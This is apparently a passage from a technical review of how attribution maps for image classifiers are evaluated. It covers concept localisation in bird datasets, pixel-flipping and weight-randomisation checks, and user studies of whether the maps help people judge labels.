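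Even so, with class-level labels the winning patch was usually near the right point for head concepts but far from it for the body and tail. An error in the map can't explain this difference. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the network used the head as a stand-in for the body, wings and tail, because the head best identifies the species and the species determines every label.

Their blurring test gave similar results. On a scale from −1 to 1, blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.755 for head concepts but by only 0.135 for the others. When they trained the same design on instance-level labels, the share of peaks near the right point fell from 80% to 59% for the head and rose from 18% to 46% for the body. It was only 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs, so better labels solved at most part of the problem.

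This is the best evidence so far that training with class-level bird labels leads networks to use the wrong part of the image. It doesn't prove that the 2023 VGG-16 network did so, though that network could use much more of the image and could have done so at least as easily. The 2023 maps could still be wrong, since a network can use the bird's head while a noisy map peaks on a branch.

### Handcrafted networks

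*AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a network trained on computer-made data may not use the features that the designers built into the data. High accuracy largely rules this out for the random cards, where nothing else predicts the card, but in many computer-made datasets a network can reach the right answer in more than one way. *XAI-Units* (2025) adds that very different networks can fit the same data equally well, so the data alone can't determine the correct attributions.

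Both therefore use artificial data and networks whose weights are set by hand. The designer knows what every neuron does, and so knows which inputs should receive relevance. The earlier two-pixel saturation example, in which the plain gradient and LRP-0 assigned zero to the wing pixel, is a small test of this kind.

Handcrafted networks are good at exposing logical faults like this one, but they are less useful for predicting which method will do best on photographs. A small network with simple weights has little of the gradient noise that degraded IG's results on the image grids, so a method could get every handcrafted case right and still give its highest score in a photograph to an irrelevant pixel of sky.

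### Models built to keep concepts in place

In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to build location into the model itself by having it compute a map for every concept as a step towards its prediction. A small layer scores each position in the image for each concept. A cross-attention step then combines these maps with a summary of the whole image to produce the concept scores. During training, a penalty favours sparse maps, but the model never receives the correct locations.

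The SL-CBM paper reports better localisation than earlier models on RIVAL-10, a set of photographs with masks for 18 attributes such as "horn" and "tail", but its figures are mixed. SL-CBM's average IoU for concepts was 16.2%, slightly below the 17.1% of an earlier model called CSS. SL-CBM scored higher only on the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the mask, at 44.6% against 39.3%. That measure favours small highlighted areas, which the sparsity penalty encourages. The CSS maps also came from Grad-CAM, so the comparison reflects differences in both the models and the map methods.

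Zhang and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the model uses the highlighted regions. For one, they kept only the highlighted part of each bird photograph and measured how much the probability of the species fell. The average drop was 4.2% with SL-CBM's concept maps and 6.8% with CSS's. This shows that the highlighted pixels are nearly enough to recognise the species, but a map for "brown wing" could pass this test while highlighting the head.

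They also replaced predicted concepts with the true labels, which reduced species errors for SL-CBM and increased them for the two comparison models. This suggests that SL-CBM's scores better match the concepts they are named for, but it doesn't test location. The design also lets information bypass the maps, because the summary of the whole image feeds into every concept score.

An outside test by Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), reported in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, gave much less favourable results. They retrained a dozen concept bottleneck models on the same pretrained network, CLIP ViT-L/14. They then made a Grad-CAM map for each concept and counted it as a hit if a 90×90-pixel window around its peak touched the annotated region.

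| Dataset | Ordinary sequential model | SL-CBM | EA-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 56.2% | 24.3% | 98.4% |
| Artificial birds (FunnyBirds) | 88.2% | 47.7% | 99.4% |
| Object parts (Pascal-Part) | 55.7% | 42.9% | 89.7% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 85.9% | 66.7% | 99.9% |

SL-CBM did worse than an ordinary sequential model on all six datasets in the study. The window covers about 16% of a 224-pixel image, so 24.3% on birds is not far above what a randomly placed window would score. Some of these poor results may be due more to Grad-CAM or the retraining than to SL-CBM itself. But if SL-CBM's design reliably kept concepts in place, it should not have fallen so far behind a model that was not designed to do so.

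In *Catch Your Concepts*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a different constraint. During training, they gradually shrink a mask around each concept map's peak, which pushes the map towards a single small area. On birds, their measure of how much activation lies away from the annotated part fell from 6.892 to 0.959. But the mask follows the map's own peak, so it can concentrate a concept on the head as easily as on the wing. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may struggle with very similar classes and misleading correlations, and their main experiments don't test whether removing the highlighted area changes the concept score.

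EA-CBM, in the last column of the table, is Yan and colleagues' own model. Unlike SL-CBM, it learns from annotated regions, and each concept score is the average of that concept's map. Without the training losses that use the regions, its hit rate on birds dropped from 98.4% to 17.8%, while species accuracy stayed at about 86%. Such high hit rates therefore come mostly from training on the kind of annotation that the test uses.

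Yan and colleagues recognise that a map in the right place doesn't establish that the model uses that part of the image, because the features at one position in a transformer can carry information from the whole image. They added a loss that trains the concept score to fall when the named region is removed and to stay steady when another region is removed. The loss hardly affected localisation on birds, where the hit rate was 98.2% without it, but it did affect how much the concept score depended on the named region. Across the six datasets, removing that region lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.84 standard deviations without the loss and by 0.20 to 3.26 with it. Removing a control region never lowered the score by more than 0.21.

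So two versions of one model can have almost identical peaks but depend on the marked region to very different degrees. Even the larger drops need some caution, because the model had learned during training to lower its score when part of the picture disappears, although the test removed regions in a different way. It may have become better at detecting a missing wing without relying any more on the wing's colour.

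## What good localisation does not show

A map can highlight the marked region without containing any information about the network, as the high scores for always pointing at the centre of a photograph showed. In *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023) compared attribution maps from seven methods, and a fixed map that highlights only the centre of the image, with records of where people looked in 50 photographs. The fixed map's average correlation with people's gaze was 0.35, compared with 0.28 for Grad-CAM, 0.20 for the plain gradient and 0.19 for IG. Only two of the seven methods scored higher than the fixed map. On a second measure of similarity, it did worse than all seven.

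ML-FEM, the method that agreed best with people's gaze (0.57), gives the same map whichever output is being explained, yet it would still point to the wing in some photographs of birds.

Tuning can cause a similar problem. Suppose a network recognises cows partly by the grass, and a researcher tunes an attribution method on masks of cows. Settings that suppress the grass will score best, even though the network used the grass as evidence. The masks cannot distinguish a setting that removes noise from one that removes evidence. In the extreme case, as Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) note in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, a map with all its relevance on one correct pixel would get perfect scores but help no one.

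### Pixel flipping

Pixel flipping tests a map against the network instead of a mask, as in the study of rainfall forecasts. A program replaces the pixels with the highest relevance, a few at a time, with black, an average colour or some other fill, and records the network's score after each step. If the network relied on those pixels, the score should fall quickly. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, use a common summary of the fall:

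$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} \big( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \big) \Big\rangle.$$

Here $f$ is the network's output for the predicted class, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of the $L$ steps, and the angle brackets denote the average over images. A high AOPC is good. Other researchers instead report the area under the curve of the remaining score, where low values are good.

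This can conflict with localisation. Suppose, for example, that the head adds 3 to a network's score for "dog", the lawn adds 2 and the body adds 1, and that the mask covers the head and body.

| Map (head, lawn, body) | Mass accuracy | Score after each removal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0, 0.3) | 1.00 | 3, 2, 0 | 1.67 |
| (3, 2, 1) | 0.67 | 3, 1, 0 | 1.33 |

If a network classifies an image by the lawn around an object, a map that highlights the lawn correctly shows what the network used. This map scores higher on pixel flipping than one that highlights the object, but lower on mass accuracy, because the lawn is outside the object's mask.

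*Playing the Network Backward* has results of this kind for ViT-B/16. The pixel-flipping column gives the area under the curve for the first 20% of pixels.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Pixel flipping (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| The paper's own method | 0.711 | 7.48 |

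The paper's own method, a sharpened version of LRP-αβ, has the best mass accuracy but does clearly worse than AttnLRP on pixel flipping. Their 95% confidence intervals, 7.31–7.64 and 6.23–6.62, do not overlap. Ordinary LRP-αβ scores about two thirds of the way from the plain gradient to AttnLRP, and the sharpened version only about a third.

Most of the damage appears late in the deletion. Over the first 5% of pixels, the sharpened and ordinary versions score 8.27 and 8.19, a difference within the margin of error. The sharpened maps therefore seem to pick out the strongest pixels about as well as the ordinary ones, but to rank the next pixels less accurately. The researchers suspect this happens because sharper maps can lose evidence outside the mask. When they chose the settings for faithfulness instead of localisation, the score improved to 6.78, still worse than AttnLRP's.

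A method can do well on both mass accuracy and pixel flipping, as AttnLRP does, and the plain gradient is worst on both. But the method with the best mass accuracy does worse than SmoothGrad on pixel flipping.

### Pictures the network has never seen

A serious weakness of pixel flipping is that a photograph with many blacked-out patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is unfamiliar and not because evidence is gone. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, looked for this effect in a ResNet-50 classifier for the CUB bird dataset. They masked 100 photographs step by step and plotted the network's internal representations in two dimensions. With 40% of the image masked, the representations were already far from those of ordinary photographs. Blurring moved them less, probably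 because a blurred photograph keeps its coarse structure.

The shape of the blacked-out areas also matters. Scattered black pixels add noise to the whole picture, even where they remove little evidence. This may be one reason IG and the plain gradient, which rate pixels individually, did well in the deletion test by Xu-Darme and colleagues. IG scored 5.2 and the plain gradient 5.8 (lower is better), compared with 13.9 for Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, and 13.1 for ML-FEM.

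On brain scans, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found the opposite: the finely structured version of their method did worse on deletion than the coarser version, at 0.510 against 0.453. They think scattered deletions damage a scan less than one solid hole does, so they distrust deletion on scans. They put more weight on insertion, which restores pixels in order of relevance and on which their method did best. But insertion also gives the network incomplete scans, so the same objection applies.

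One control would be to repeat the deletion on each photograph using the map from a different photograph. The deleted pixels would still form the method's typical pattern of holes, but the pattern would not be based on the photograph being tested. Only the difference between the two results would be evidence for the map.

The reverse test, which keeps the highlighted pixels and removes the rest, is even easier to pass with an uninformative map. Xu-Darme and colleagues tried a map that is uniform except for one corner. Almost the whole picture remained, so the network's confidence dropped by an average of 0.00, the best result of any method. SL-CBM's small drop on bird photographs came from this type of test.

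### When the same test reverses the ranking

Tomsett and colleagues showed how much the details of pixel flipping can matter. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which has 32×32-pixel images in ten classes. The network had no biases, so gradient times input was equivalent to LRP-ε. They also tested Deep Taylor decomposition, which uses LRP with α = 1, β = 0 in the hidden layers, and SHAP, which estimates each pixel's average effect on the output. As a control, they added an edge detector that doesn't use the network.

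Gradient times input came first when removed pixels were filled with the average colour, but SHAP came first when they were filled with random colours. The pixels with the lowest values were then removed first, so that a good map should keep the score high for longer. In this test, the edge detector and Deep Taylor did best and gradient times input came last. The change in deletion order had made two versions of LRP swap places.

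Part of the reason is that the edge detector and Deep Taylor give low values to large areas of uniform colour, and filling these with the average colour removes little information. Gradient times input also has negative values, so the reversed test removed its most negative pixels first, not the ones closest to zero. Sorting by absolute value would be a fairer way to find the least relevant pixels.

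The rankings also varied from one picture to the next. Tomsett and colleagues measured the agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every picture and 0 if the rankings are random. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. So the method with the best average may still give a poor map for a particular photograph.

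These results come from one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as an illustration of what can go wrong. They mean that a small lead with one fill and one order of deletion is weak evidence. They don't overturn the ViT-B/16 result, because the gap there is large and selectivity, another deletion measure, gives the same ordering (5.11 for the paper's own method and 4.58 for AttnLRP).

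Localisation tests can be more consistent. Fresz and colleagues tested maps on grids of four photographs, scoring each map by the share of its positive relevance that fell on the correct photographs. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the consistency of these scores, measured by alpha, was 0.71. But a consistent measure can still reward the wrong thing, as it would if maps that outline the main object scored higher on every photograph.

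### Randomising the weights

If a map hardly changes when someone replaces the trained weights with random ones, it can't explain much of what the network learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed this check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The check randomises the layers one after another, starting at the output, and compares each new map with the original.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran the check on a network that classifies brain tumours. Of the eight existing methods they tested, LayerCAM had the best pointing score, at 30.7%. After they randomised only the final classifier, LayerCAM's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.920 with the originals, compared with 0.330 for Grad-CAM. The correlation for LayerCAM fell to about 0.55 when they also randomised some of the trained layers below it, so they go a little too far in concluding that its maps depend mostly on the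 structure of the image. But the first result does show that the maps hardly depend on how the classifier uses its features. In a concept bottleneck model, the concept neurons are usually that final layer, so a method like this could give almost the same map for every concept.

*Playing the Network Backward* randomises nearly all the weights and reports the rank correlation between absolute values in the old and new maps.

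| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.013 | 0.148 | −0.003 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.233 | 0.010 |
| IG | 0.207 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| LRP-ε | 0.341 | 0.250 | 0.165 |
| LRP-γ | 0.092 | 0.254 | 0.027 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.299 | 0.217 | 0.454 |
| The paper's own method | 0.284 | 0.180 | 0.450 |

LRP-ε keeps more of its map than any other method on VGG-16, and the two versions of LRP-αβ keep the most on ViT-B/16. The ViT-B/16 figures need some caution, because the researchers did not change the weights that produce the queries, keys and values.

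A low correlation is not a reason to choose a method. The plain gradient does very well on this measure on ViT-B/16, yet it localises objects poorly on that network. A map of freshly drawn random noise would also get a correlation of about zero.

A moderate correlation doesn't prove that a map is bad, either. In 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues, several of whom had helped to invent LRP, replied to this kind of check. *Playing the Network Backward* summarises their argument that similarity can stay misleadingly high because randomisation preserves structure from the input and the scale of the activations. When only the upper layers are random, the neurons below them are as active as before, and the most active ones still tend to contribute the most. Even a perfect map of the randomised network would then resemble the original map.

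A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be for gradient times input. Let $g_i$ be the gradient at pixel $i$ before randomisation and $g'_i$ the gradient afterwards, and suppose that the two are unrelated. The maps $x_i g_i$ and $x_i g'_i$ still share the factor $x_i$. On a logarithmic scale,

$$\log|x_i g_i| = \log|x_i| + \log|g_i|, \qquad \log|x_i g'_i| = \log|x_i| + \log|g'_i|.$$

If pixel values and gradients are independent and follow normal distributions centred on zero, each term on the right has the same variance, so the correlation between the two sums is 0.5. IG also multiplies by pixel values, measured relative to a baseline, and LRP-ε is close to gradient times input in a ReLU network. Their correlations of 0.17 to 0.34 could therefore come from the photograph alone, even if the gradients changed completely. The plain gradient is not multiplied by pixel values, which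 fits its much lower correlations.

The researchers also compared the paths that relevance takes through the network, and found that they changed greatly even when the maps stayed similar. As they acknowledge, this doesn't help a user, who sees only the map. On VGG-16, the distance between paths for LRP-αβ is also uninformative, because it reaches its maximum of 1 even for two photographs of the same class in the same trained network.

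The check is most useful for rejecting a method whose maps barely change, as happened with LayerCAM. Differences between 0.1 and 0.3 are a poor basis for ranking methods.

### What people do with the maps

Even a faithful map may not help anyone. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 320 lay users and 11 experts, who judged whether a ResNet-34 network had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. Some saw only these, while others also saw either a map or the three most similar training photographs with the same label. The map came from Grad-CAM, Extremal Perturbation (which searches for the pixels that best preserve the network's confidence) or a program that finds the most conspicuous object. Some labels were correct, some were ordinary mistakes, and some were mistakes caused by deliberate, nearly invisible changes to the pixels.

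| Shown with the confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of map did not differ significantly, although the conspicuous-object maps had no connection to the network under test. On dog breeds, people who saw Extremal Perturbation maps did significantly worse than people who saw no map. These maps often highlighted a broad area of the dog's body without picking out the feature that distinguishes one breed from another. On the deliberately altered dog photographs, any kind of explanation tended to make people accept the wrong label.

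Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether people did better on photographs where the map had a better localisation score. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation with people's accuracy was 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for a test that uses a box drawn around the highlighted area. In all the other comparisons, the correlation was between −0.12 and 0.07.

These correlations are probably too low, because each combination of photograph and map had as few as two viewers, which makes the accuracy for a single photograph very noisy. Suppose people's true accuracy averages 85% and varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 15 points. With two answers per photograph, only 30% of the variance in measured accuracy would come from real differences between photographs, and a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.22.

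They also calculated the correlations only for photographs that the network had labelled correctly, so the results don't show whether well-placed maps help people catch mistakes, which is a main reason for showing maps. A map that outlines the dog in a photograph could make a wrong label look as convincing as a correct one.

Nguyen and colleagues did not test LRP, and they dropped plain gradients and IG from their study after a pilot because the maps were too noisy to be useful to people. They cite an earlier experiment in which IG maps failed to improve people's guesses of age from photographs of faces. In their own study, the experts did better with similar photographs (76.7%) than with Grad-CAM (68.0%), but these groups had only six and five people.

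### What a correct peak leaves out

Suppose the map for "brown wing" is faithful and its peak is on the wing. The wing might supply 90% of the score, or it might supply 20% while sixteen other places supply 5% each. The peak is on the wing in both cases, but in the second the network would still predict "brown wing" if a branch hid the wing.

If one area of a map is twice as bright as another, that doesn't mean it mattered twice as much to the network. Pixel flipping does not check this. As Gomez and colleagues point out, it uses only the order of the pixels, so one can sharpen a map to a single bright spot without changing its score. They therefore measured the correlation between each area's value and the change in the network's output when they masked that area. On the bird photographs, the correlation was 0.32 to 0.57 for five common methods, none of them LRP, IG or plain gradients. When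 they started from a blurred photograph and restored the areas one by one, it was between −0.12 and −0.04.

The peak also leaves out evidence against the concept. Suppose the wing adds 5 to the score for "brown wing" and a white throat subtracts 4.5. The total is 0.5, which gives a probability of 62%. Covering the throat would raise the probability to 99%, but someone who looked only at the peak would not know that the throat mattered.

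Existing methods may not be reliable enough to fill this gap. Fresz and colleagues tested LRP, IG, SHAP and a type of network that produces its own maps, measuring how much of the relevance on photographs of other classes was negative. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, even the best method averaged less than 60%, where random signs would give 50%. The measure may be too strict, since a sports car elsewhere in the grid need not lower the score for "tabby cat". If the car has no effect on the score, the sign of any small relevance there means little.

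Finally, the position of a map's peak doesn't show which property the network used. The network may have responded to the wing's colour, its pattern or its outline against the sky. The peak can be on the right part even when the network predicts the wrong colour, as with the redstart's throat. Recolouring the wing while keeping its shape would separate these possibilities better than covering it, because covering removes all three properties.

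### Choosing a second test

For debugging a network, a localisation score is best combined with tests that change the photograph, such as recolouring or blurring the wing and then another part of similar size. The same tests are useful for any area outside the mask that has high relevance. They should cover many photographs, including some that the network gets wrong, because the network may use different evidence in different photographs.

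Choosing an attribution method calls for pixel flipping, with at least two ways of filling the deleted pixels and both orders of deletion. The comparison should include an edge detector and maps taken from other photographs, so that a method doesn't score well just because of the pattern of holes it leaves in the image. Reporting how often one method beats another, photograph by photograph, would reveal inconsistency that an average hides. Randomising the weights first is a useful filter. For concept maps, randomising just the concept layer quickly finds methods that ignore the chosen concept.

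If the maps are for users, the second test has to involve people doing the task the maps are meant to support. It must include some wrong answers from the network, and it must compare people who see the maps with one group that sees no maps and another that sees maps that don't depend on the network. Relating people's accuracy to the quality of individual maps also requires far more than two viewers per photograph.

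A method that localises well may still produce very different maps for two nearly identical photographs. When LRP-αβ was sharpened on ViT-B/16 in *Playing the Network Backward*, a measure of how much the map changes under slight changes to the photograph rose from 0.166 to 0.729. The version with the best mass accuracy could therefore be a poor choice for daily use by a doctor or inspector.
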